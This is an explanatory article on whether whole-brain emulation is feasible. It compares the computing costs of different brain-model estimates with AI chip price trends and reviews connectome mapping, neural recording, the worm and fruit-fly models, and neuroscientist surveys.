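Nvidia's top consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia announced it in January 2025 at $1,999. By about September 2026, the cheapest one in the United States cost $4,999 because chipmakers and memory makers were diverting parts to AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* gives a starting price of $6,599 in mid-November. German prices had begun to ease by the end of November, but Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) still lists nothing below €7,176, including tax.

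For data-centre chips, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. To compare chips that use different precisions, Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² of these "bit-operations" per second. At 16-bit precision, that is:

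1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 16 = 8.75 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar

This slightly overstates the speed of the newest chips, which are unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the peak speed of Nvidia's B300 as 4,500 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits and 14,000 at 4 bits, rather than the 9,000 that the usual doubling would give. If Epoch's average reflects the 4-bit speeds, the true 16-bit figure could be about a third lower.

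Bernstein's figure for a Rubin rack is 2,520 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, but that probably assumes the chips double their speed by skipping zeros, which works only on suitable data. Bernstein's figure for a rack of the previous generation, 720 petaFLOP/s, is more than double the 324 petaFLOP/s that 72 chips would deliver at 4,500 teraFLOP/s each. A brain model may not have its zeros in the right places, so the table uses half of Bernstein's Rubin figure, with Bernstein's price of $9.1 million.

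| FLOP/s | Estimate it comes from | RTX 5090 cards, 32-bit | Average AI chips, 16-bit | Rubin racks, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, matching the brain's abilities | $66,000 | $11,000 | $7,200 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, all the brain's regions | $660,000 | $114,000 | $72,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | Roadmap, spiking network | $66 million | $11 million | $7.2 million |
| 10²² | Roadmap, electrophysiology | $660 billion | $114 billion | $72 billion |
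| 10²⁵ | Roadmap, metabolome | $660 trillion | $114 trillion | $72 trillion |

The prices in the first two columns cover only the cards or chips. The Rubin prices also include the rest of the rack, but a fraction as small as a thousandth of a rack can't be bought separately.

If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a small company can already afford enough computing to match the brain's abilities, though it would also need the software. A university or a government laboratory could afford the computing for a spiking network. Chips that supply the 10²² FLOP/s for electrophysiology would cost more than half of the roughly $196 billion that buyers spent in 2025 on the AI chips Epoch tracks. At that rate of spending, buying the chips for the metabolome model would take nearly six centuries.

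Renting hardware makes the lower estimates look much cheaper to meet. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a B300 rental price of $10.85 an hour in late November. By the usual rule, a B300 performs about 2,250 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, so five of them provide slightly more than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for about $54 an hour. At that price, $1,000 buys Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but only for about 18 hours.

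### Did $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing?

Kurzweil forecast a machine that someone could own, and by that standard his forecast clearly failed. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on average AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, less than a hundredth of what he had forecast for around 2020. Even with the more generous count of 4-bit operations, the shortfall would be nearly thirtyfold.

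The best-value chip in Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e, gives about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average. But Epoch's price for it is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

The price forecast is much more accurate if the brain needs only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the lower figure that a reviewer attributes to Kurzweil's 2024 book. That much computing cost about $1,100 in AI chips at the end of 2025, so the forecast was about five years late. If the brain needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the forecast is still a long way from coming true.

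Moravec had long used roughly that lower figure, measured in instructions per second, and in the 1990s he predicted that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. Grace converts his estimate to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom found between the two measures in real computers. By her conversion, $1,000 of AI chips at the end of 2025 had nearly three times the speed he thought necessary.

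But by 2009 Moravec was less confident. He thought that cost and size had fallen more slowly since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which moved his date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown, and in 2015 she found prices in line with his earlier projection. His original date has held up better than his revision as a forecast of hardware prices, though this doesn't show whether his estimate for the brain was right.

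Grace's forecast was too optimistic about how fast prices would fall. She estimated in 2015 that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s cost about $100,000 an hour, and calculated that the cost would reach $100 an hour in 2027 if prices kept falling tenfold every four years. In late November 2026 it was about $4,800 an hour at the B300's rental price. That is about a 20-fold fall since 2015, or tenfold every nine years.

Some of that gap is recent. Between January and October 2026, rental prices rose 120% for Nvidia's B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. The purchase price of an RTX 5090 more than tripled in less than two years, which cancelled out almost three years of progress at the usual rate. Such shortages may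 pass, but they show that better chips don't guarantee cheaper computing by any particular date.

### When would 10¹⁸ FLOP/s cost $1,000?

If performance per dollar keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until something becomes affordable is:

years = doubling time × log₂(today's cost ÷ target cost)

The logarithm counts how many times the price has to halve. For 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the average AI chips at the end of 2025 cost $11.4 million, so reaching $1,000 takes:

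log₂(11,400,000 ÷ 1,000) = log₂(11,400) ≈ 13.5 halvings

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, which means doubling every 1.7 years:

13.5 × 1.7 ≈ 23 years, or late 2048

Other published trends give later dates from the same starting point.

| Trend in performance per dollar | Doubling time | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold since 2023 | 1.7 years | 23 | 2048 |
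| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 years | 27 | 2053 |
| Epoch AI, older set of graphics chips | 2.46 years | 33 | 2059 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 34 | 2060 |

Epoch's recent trend is based on only 12 quarters of sales. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch's 90% range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which puts the date between 2044 and 2057.

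A longer comparison gives some support to the faster trend. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is a little over five doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. But Epoch's older data, which cover many more kinds of graphics chip, show slower progress.

Part of the improvement also came from changes that chipmakers can't keep repeating. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and special circuits for multiplying matrices in 2017, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that together these increased 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Switching to shorter numbers is another such change, because a chip that already uses 4-bit numbers has little left to gain from shorter ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise popular claims about Nvidia's progress for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds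 on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of growth.

A model that needed 64-bit arithmetic would take much longer to become cheap to run. On data-centre chips with few 64-bit units, performance per dollar has grown by only 4.9% a year, doubling about every 14 years. Thirteen and a half doublings would take nearly two centuries, and the starting price would be higher too.

Kurzweil's forecast is likely to be about 17 years late. By the same formula, with a doubling time of 1.7 years, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $1,000 in about 2037. The delay is longer for his later milestones because he assumed faster growth. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument for a Singularity in about 2045, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. At Epoch's rate, $1,000 would buy those amounts in about 2043 and 2094.

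### The roadmap's million-dollar dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing for each kind of emulation. They were unsure which trend to trust, so they gave one set of dates based on supercomputers and another based on commodity computers. The table compares those dates, which AI Impacts reproduces, with new ones calculated from the 16-bit prices at the end of 2025.

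| FLOP/s for $1 million | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend | New date, doubling every 1.7 years | New date, doubling every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (spiking network) | 2019 | 2042 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10²² (electrophysiology) | 2033 | 2068 | 2054 | 2067 |
| 10²⁵ (metabolome) | 2044 | 2087 | 2071 | 2091 |

Only one of the six original dates has passed, and it was wrong. $1 million was supposed to buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019, but at the end of 2025 it bought less than a tenth of that. The other supercomputer dates will probably be wrong too, because they are based on performance per dollar doubling about every 13 months.

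The commodity dates assume a doubling roughly every 23 months, which is much closer to what has happened since. The first date, 2042, now looks too late. Even starting from the inflated November 2026 price of RTX 5090 cards, the cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would fall to $1 million before 2040 if performance per dollar resumed doubling every 1.7 years. The two later dates look reasonable, since the new estimates fall a little before 2068 and on either side of 2087.

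At Epoch's rate, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain shifts the date when that much computing becomes cheap by 5.6 years. Correcting the roadmap's arithmetic raises the estimate for the spiking network to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which moves its date from about 2032 to 2037. The correction also lowers the estimate for electrophysiology to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which moves its date from 2054 to about 2049.

### Why memory could take much longer

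These dates are for arithmetic alone. The roadmap's spiking network also needs 8 petabytes of memory. In May 2026, standard computer memory cost $12 to $16 a gigabyte under contract, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price, 8 petabytes would cost $96 million to $128 million, about ten times as much as the processors. Storing just one four-byte number for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would cost about $5 million to $6 million.

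The memory attached directly to an AI chip is faster, but there isn't much of it. About 445 B300s provide 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Each has 270 gigabytes of memory, so together they hold 0.12 petabytes, less than a third of what the synaptic strengths alone require. Holding all 8 petabytes would take nearly 30,000 B300s.

Memory has also become cheaper more slowly than arithmetic. Across all the data-centre chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, memory per dollar rose by 9% a year, doubling about every eight years. Cutting the cost of storing the synaptic strengths from $5 million to $1,000 would take about 12 doublings, or around a century at that rate.

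A century is probably too pessimistic. Most of an AI chip's price is for its processors, so memory per dollar of chip is a poor guide to the price of memory. In the roadmap's data, which end in the 2000s, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years. If that trend returned, enough memory to store the synaptic strengths would cost $1,000 in about 18 years. But prices are currently rising, and computer memory cost about six times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier.

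Moving data causes a similar problem, because the speed at which data-centre chips read their memory has improved by at most 8% a year per dollar. CerebroSim, one of the human-sized networks, sustained about 1% of its computer's peak speed. If a simulation has to sustain 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a buyer with similar software would need about 90 times as many chips, and the $1,000 date would move from 2048 to about 2060. Better software could shorten that delay, but 2048 is best read as the earliest plausible date for a copy of the brain's wiring. A functional match might not be so limited, because a program that does the brain's tasks by another method needn't store every synapse.

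### Supercomputers and the brain's 20 watts

Researchers can use supercomputers instead of waiting for $1,000 machines. In *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019), Jun Igarashi and colleagues estimated which computers would be fast enough. They had used Japan's K computer to simulate 6.04 billion spiking neurons arranged in layers like those of the cortex, more than a third of the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex. They estimated that adding the rest of the cortex and the cerebellum would take more than four times the computing resources.

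Igarashi and colleagues expected supercomputers of the 2020s to be about 100 times as fast as K, so that exascale machines could run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. CerebroSim has shown that they were right about size, but its mostly random wiring is hardly realistic. They also expected memory to grow far less than speed. They estimated that each node of K's successor could hold a patch of cortex only twice as large as a node of K could.

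An exascale supercomputer typically costs about $600 million. At that price, El Capitan provides roughly 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, about a thirtieth of what AI chips provide at 16-bit precision. The gap is largely because supercomputer rankings count 64-bit operations. The supercomputer's price also covers the whole machine, including the fast links between processors that a large brain simulation needs.

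El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, or 1.5 million times the brain's 20 watts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it for a year would cost about $39 million. At the same rate, a brain's power would cost $26 a year.

AI chips come much closer to the brain's energy efficiency if Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right. A B300 uses up to 1,100 watts, and at 16-bit precision it needs about 490 of them to reach that speed. That is 24 times what the brain uses, not counting the rest of the computer. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance per watt of each year's best Nvidia chip has doubled every 1.6 years. If that continued, a chip could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts in the early 2030s and 10¹⁶ in the late 2030s. Those dates are probably too early, because the trend includes the large gains from adding 16-bit and matrix hardware.

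Detailed copies would need far more power. Rubin racks performing 10²² FLOP/s at 8-bit precision would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. They would need 1,700 gigawatts to run the metabolome model, which takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

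## If computing were cheap, what would still be missing?

Kurzweil expected the software and data for a brain model to follow the hardware, because scanning tools and brain databases were also improving exponentially. The cost of mapping a neuron gives a rough check on this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron and its synapses cost about $16,500 in the first wiring diagram of an animal, a worm, published in 1986. In recent work on larval zebrafish it cost about $100, with both figures in 2025 dollars. That is a 165-fold fall in about 39 years:

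log₂(165) ≈ 7.4 halvings, or one every 5.3 years

AI chip performance per dollar has recently doubled every 1.7 years, while brain mapping has become cheaper at about a third of that pace. Besides a wiring map, researchers would also have to know how each cell and synapse behaves, record a living brain to fit and check the emulation, and agree on what counts as success.

### Mapping the wiring

To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 20 nanometres per slice, one millimetre of fibre passes through 50,000 images,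 and one mistake can attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong cell.

For a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, the number of 20-nanometre voxels is:

1.2 × 10⁻³ m³ ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁸ m)³ = 1.5 × 10²⁰

At two bytes each, they take up 300 exabytes. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the total to 2.3 exabytes. The largest data centres can hold that much.

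Taking the images is harder. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams and average at most about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. One microscope would need about 24,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in a decade would take 2,400. Imaging at 10 nanometres would produce eight times as many voxels and require about 19,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had proofread.

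At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If the price kept halving every 5.3 years, the total would take about 70 years to fall to $1 billion. The starting figure is very rough because neurons differ widely. Proofreading just the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour, but the cerebellum's many small neurons may be cheaper to trace.

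The time and money needed to map a brain have also fallen in jumps. In the fruit fly, tracing a neuron by hand took 11.2 hours in 2018, while proofreading a software-traced one took 19 minutes by 2021. Cost estimates for the mouse have dropped even faster, according to two that Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, compares in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging all 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough.

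He credits three techniques. The first is expansion microscopy, in which researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells in water and enlarges it up to twenty times. Light microscopes can then show details otherwise too small for them to show. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a standard light microscope to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that speed, 75 microscopes running continuously could image a whole mouse brain in about five years.

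The second technique, from the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio, makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which act as barcodes. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, so software can join them even across a damaged slice. In a small block of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

The third is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take:

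5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

If people worked all of those hours for $10 an hour, the proofreading would cost $74 million. Schons's total is therefore plausible, though it leaves only $26 million for everything else.

Nobody has used any of these techniques on a whole mammalian brain at the resolution needed to trace every connection. PATHFINDER's results come from a preprint and depend on high-quality images. The barcodes require viruses to carry new genes into nearly every neuron, but the intravenous virus that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reaches only 5% to 20% of cells. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

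Even so, these techniques could greatly reduce the cost of a wiring map of the human brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so mapping it at Schons's price per cubic millimetre would cost about $240 billion, slightly more than buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. There is no obvious physical barrier to making the map.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and where they touch. They reveal little about which ion channels a cell has, or about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts and how quickly its effect fades. They can also miss the electrical gap junctions between cells, which are only about two nanometres wide.

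Expansion microscopy can supply some of this information because it preserves proteins that researchers can stain. They have located more than 20 kinds of protein in a single piece of mouse brain. Tavakoli and colleagues could tell synapses that excite the next cell from those that inhibit it, and could see gap junctions. But images of proteins still don't measure what a synapse does. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording from living neurons and then mapping the receptors in the same cells, to find out which molecules a modeller needs to know about.

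Researchers can also infer the missing values from a circuit's function. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fruit fly's visual system. They took the connections from electron microscopy and adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. The simulated cells then behaved in several ways like real ones, and some responded only to movement in a particular direction. The model depended heavily on accurate data about which neurons connect and which synapses excite or inhibit.

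This is encouraging because the researchers fitted the model without recordings of every cell. But they did need to know what the circuit does, and it is much harder to write down a training task for the parts of the human brain that handle abstract thought.

### Recording a brain at work

Modellers need recordings of neural activity to set a model's unknown values and to check the finished model. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual spikes. The table shows some of the largest recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

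| Animal | Neurons | Neurons recorded at once | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 150 | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | 100,000 | about 80,000 | 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 100,000 | 25,000 to 33,000 | over 200 |
| Mouse | 70 million | up to 1 million | 2 |
| Human | 86 billion | about 100 | enough to detect single spikes |

Most of the large recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows into them, which happens when they are active. The glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Voltage imaging is faster, but the zebrafish result that used it comes from a single fish.

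Brain tissue scatters light, which makes larger brains hard to record even with ample funding. Microscopes can image individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a living mouse. Electrodes reach deeper but sample few cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

Recording a brain's activity may not be enough to choose the right model of it, because models with different internal settings can produce the same activity. To tell the models apart, experimenters have to interfere with the brain. In optogenetics, they add genes that make chosen neurons respond to light, switch those neurons on or off, and see how the others react. They can't currently do this in living people.

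Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to start with small animals, where they can measure both wiring and activity. Researchers would learn rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then apply them to brains they can map but can't fully record. The plan makes sense, but nobody knows how well rules learned from a fish or a fly would work in a human brain.

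### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after a 15-year project that relied on tracing neurons by hand. An ordinary computer has more than enough power to simulate its roughly 300 neurons, but the worm still has no accepted emulation, and no model reproduces its full range of behaviour.

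One reason is that the diagram doesn't show what the connections do. Many of the worm's neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. OpenWorm, a collaborative project begun in 2011, had to estimate many of the missing values from other species. Its simulated worm can make basic crawling movements, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system drives the body and receives no sensory feedback.

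BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag path as it follows a chemical trail. Its developers could check their models of single cells against recordings from only five neurons. They adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms, which doesn't guarantee that each connection is right.

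The diagram also misses some of the signals. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which can carry signals that bypass the synapses. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring. Even a perfect simulation of the diagram would therefore get parts of the worm's behaviour wrong. None of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

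The original diagram also combined parts of several worms. Later maps showed that as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much those differences matter for a simulation.

The last problem is a shortage of suitable recordings. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, or less than 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from how accuracy improved with more data that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

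Part of the problem is organisational. Worms are cheap to keep, but the data are scattered across many laboratories, and no single laboratory has all the expertise. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron to measure how it responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The lack of a worm emulation is therefore strong evidence that a wiring diagram and plenty of computing power aren't enough, but it gives little reason to think emulation is impossible.

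### A fruit-fly model that responds to sugar

A model of the fruit-fly brain has done much better with little more than a wiring diagram. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, using the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations for every neuron. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their connection, and each cell's predicted chemical messenger determined whether the cell excited or inhibited its targets.

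The only number left to adjust was the effect of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that 100 spikes a second in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

The researchers then activated different taste neurons in the model, along with neurons that detect movement of the antennae and trigger grooming. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments that switched the corresponding neurons on or off. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. In the model, one little-understood group of taste neurons also appeared to inhibit feeding.

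The model had only one adjustable number, so the researchers could hardly have tuned it to fit so many separate results. The wiring must therefore contain a lot of information about what these circuits do. But both circuits were already well understood, and much of the testing was about which neurons are necessary or sufficient for a response, which is easier to predict than exactly when each neuron fires or what a fly will do next.

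The model also has no activity until someone stimulates it, whereas a real brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions and most slow chemical signalling. It has no body, so "feeding" means that the right motor neurons fired. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no simulation in which the whole fly brain had even its normal background activity. Shiu co-wrote their review, so its favourable account of his model isn't independent, although it does list these limitations.

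Other researchers have simulated the fly's body. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments, and in 2024 its developers connected it to Lappalainen's visual network so that it could follow another fly. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues produced a simulated fly that walks and flies much like a real one. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network that was trained partly by imitating recorded movements and does not use a fly's wiring.

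### What would count as success?

Vaxenburg's fly shows why realistic behaviour can't be the only test of an emulation, and predicting neural activity has a similar weakness as a test. ZAPBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. Researchers train a model on most of the data and test how well it predicts the rest, including activity in a situation left out of the training data. This is useful for comparing models, but a model could score well without being an emulation. For example, one of the first models tested was a neural network that predicted future frames of the recording directly from earlier ones, without representing the fish's wiring, body or senses.

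Predicting the effects of interfering with the brain is a harder test. If researchers silence a group of neurons in a living animal, and a model built without data from that experiment predicts the effect, the model has probably captured some of the real causes. Shiu's model passed such tests for two circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues want a standard that combines behaviour, neural activity and controlled interference, but the field hasn't agreed on one.

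Such a standard would be hard to apply to people because most of these experiments are impossible in a living human. Relatives could ask a copy of a particular person about shared memories that nobody had written down. Good answers would be impressive, but the questions would test only a small part of what was in the original brain.

In 2023, Schons found brain emulation absurd. He now writes in Asimov Press that readers may plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. He thinks the first emulations of simple animals, such as flies or larval fish, could arrive within years. Those would test his forecast long before anyone could try to emulate a human brain.

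### Does the genome show that the brain is simple?

Researchers might need much less of this data if the brain follows a few principles that they can discover and program directly. Kurzweil defended a version of this idea in a 2010 dispute with the biologist P. Z. Myers, described in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. The dispute began after the press reported that Kurzweil had predicted in a talk that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by 2020. He replied that he had said 2030.

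Kurzweil's argument starts from the size of the human genome. It contains about 800 million bytes of information, but it is so repetitive that he thought it could be compressed to about 50 million. He accepted that how genes give rise to a brain is complicated, but argued that the genome still "constrains the amount of information in the brain" before the brain interacts with its environment. He also said that the brain itself is repetitive, with the cerebellum repeating a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times and the cortex repeating a more complex module about a billion times.

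Myers objected that genes don't contain a design for the brain. They encode proteins, and the brain's structure emerges from complex interactions among those proteins. The Skepticblog author adds that experience shapes the structure too. For example, the visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. So no finished brain exists "prior to" its environment for the genome to describe. He also argues that the repeated modules aren't interchangeable, because each has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

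Kurzweil replied that he had never claimed anyone could work out the brain's design from the genome alone. He and Myers agreed that researchers have to study the brain itself, but they still disputed whether the genome's small size shows that the task is manageable.

Kurzweil is right that the genome can't specify every connection. Listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses at 37 bits each would take about 460 terabytes, roughly nine million times the size of his compressed genome. The genes must supply general rules, while chance and experience determine most of the details, so the instructions for growing a generic human brain might be fairly short.

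But a short recipe may be very hard to use. Someone would have to simulate how a brain grows, including the cells and surroundings that the genome relies on, or discover how the finished brain works. Kurzweil himself estimated that a general brain model would need 10¹³ bits of memory, about 25,000 times the size of the compressed genome. The argument applies even less to copying a particular person, since the genome doesn't contain that person's memories.

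The Skepticblog author also questions whether progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil liked to compare brain research to the Human Genome Project, which started slowly and finished early. The author replies that the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, while understanding the brain may get harder as researchers learn more. His example of stalled progress, speech recognition, has since improved enormously, but the distinction is still useful. Mapping a connectome is fairly similar to reading a genome, because each extra cubic millimetre takes roughly the same work, and cheaper machines help directly. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much remains to be understood about how the brain works.

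The worm is a good test of whether a short description makes a brain easy to emulate. Its 1986 diagram has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions between neurons. Identifying one of 300 neurons takes 9 bits, so the whole list needs:

5,600 × 18 bits ≈ 100,000 bits, or about 13 kilobytes

That is about a four-thousandth of Kurzweil's compressed genome, and forty years of having it hasn't been enough to emulate the worm.

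## What do surveys of researchers say about brain emulation?

In the largest survey on the subject, the typical neuroscientist gave human brain emulation a 50% chance of being achieved by about 2125. That is about eighty years later than Kurzweil's date for uploading a whole brain. Among people who study AI, only a minority has ever expected machines to first reach human-level intelligence through emulation.

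### Four beliefs that a survey might measure

Someone who "believes in" brain emulation might believe any of these:

- Emulation is possible in principle.
- Somebody will achieve it some day.
- Somebody will achieve it soon.
- It is the likely route to machines as capable as people.

A researcher can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. A neuroscientist might think emulation is physically possible but doubt that anyone will ever pay for it. An AI researcher might expect a human emulation within fifty years but think that other machines will match human abilities long before then.

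*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) is a survey of neuroscientists that covers the first three beliefs. Two older polls of people interested in AI, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), cover the fourth. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) covers a related but different question, which kind of computer system would be the first to have conscious experiences.

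| Survey | Date of answers | Who answered | Responses | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | January 2011 | People at a conference on machine intelligence | 35 | Whether the first human-level machine will be an emulation |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups with an interest in AI | 170 | Whether emulation will contribute to human-level machines |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | August to October 2024 | Neuroscientists | 312 | Whether emulation is possible, and when it will happen |
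| Caviola and Saad | February and March 2025 | Specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting | 67 | Whether a brain simulation could be conscious, and whether it will be the first machine that is |

### Who answered the neuroscience survey?

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues invited two groups to complete a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes. The first was 305 researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, or on closely related topics. The second was 4,125 people whose email addresses appeared in the 2022 to 2024 abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. People who finished the questionnaire received a gift card worth $75 in the first group or $20 in the second.

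Some addresses didn't work, but the emails reached 273 engram researchers, of whom 33 responded (12.1%), and 3,830 people from COSYNE, of whom 279 responded (7.3%). Of these 312 respondents, only 230 answered every mandatory question, or 5.6% of everyone the emails reached. The questions about dates for emulation came in the fifth of six parts, so the number of people who answered them is probably closer to 230 than 312.

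More than nine in ten neuroscientists on the list didn't respond, and they may differ from those who did. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for emulation sought the survey out. The payment probably helped too, since far fewer people replied when the researchers first wrote to a tenth of the COSYNE group without offering money.

The choice of conference may also have skewed the results, because many people who attend COSYNE build mathematical models of the brain and may find emulation more plausible than neuroscientists in general do. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that the engram researchers serve as a check on this, since most of them study animal behaviour, but a group of 33 is too small to be much of a check.

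### Do neuroscientists think memories are in the wiring?

An emulation of a particular brain has to include its memories, so it matters where the brain stores them. In 2016, a group of prominent memory researchers wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that memories are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim in a survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details.

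The participants' other answers make this result less encouraging for anyone hoping to copy a brain from its connectome. The researchers also asked which features someone would have to measure to read a memory from a snapshot of a brain. Most participants thought that at least some of the types and locations of individual biomolecules would be necessary. A majority was willing to ignore only details at the scale of atoms or smaller.

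The two results don't have to conflict. Someone can think that a memory consists of synaptic strengths, and that measuring those strengths in a dead brain requires examining the synapses' molecules. On that view, a wiring map would not be enough to recover the memory, even though a simulation might need only one number per synapse once those numbers were known.

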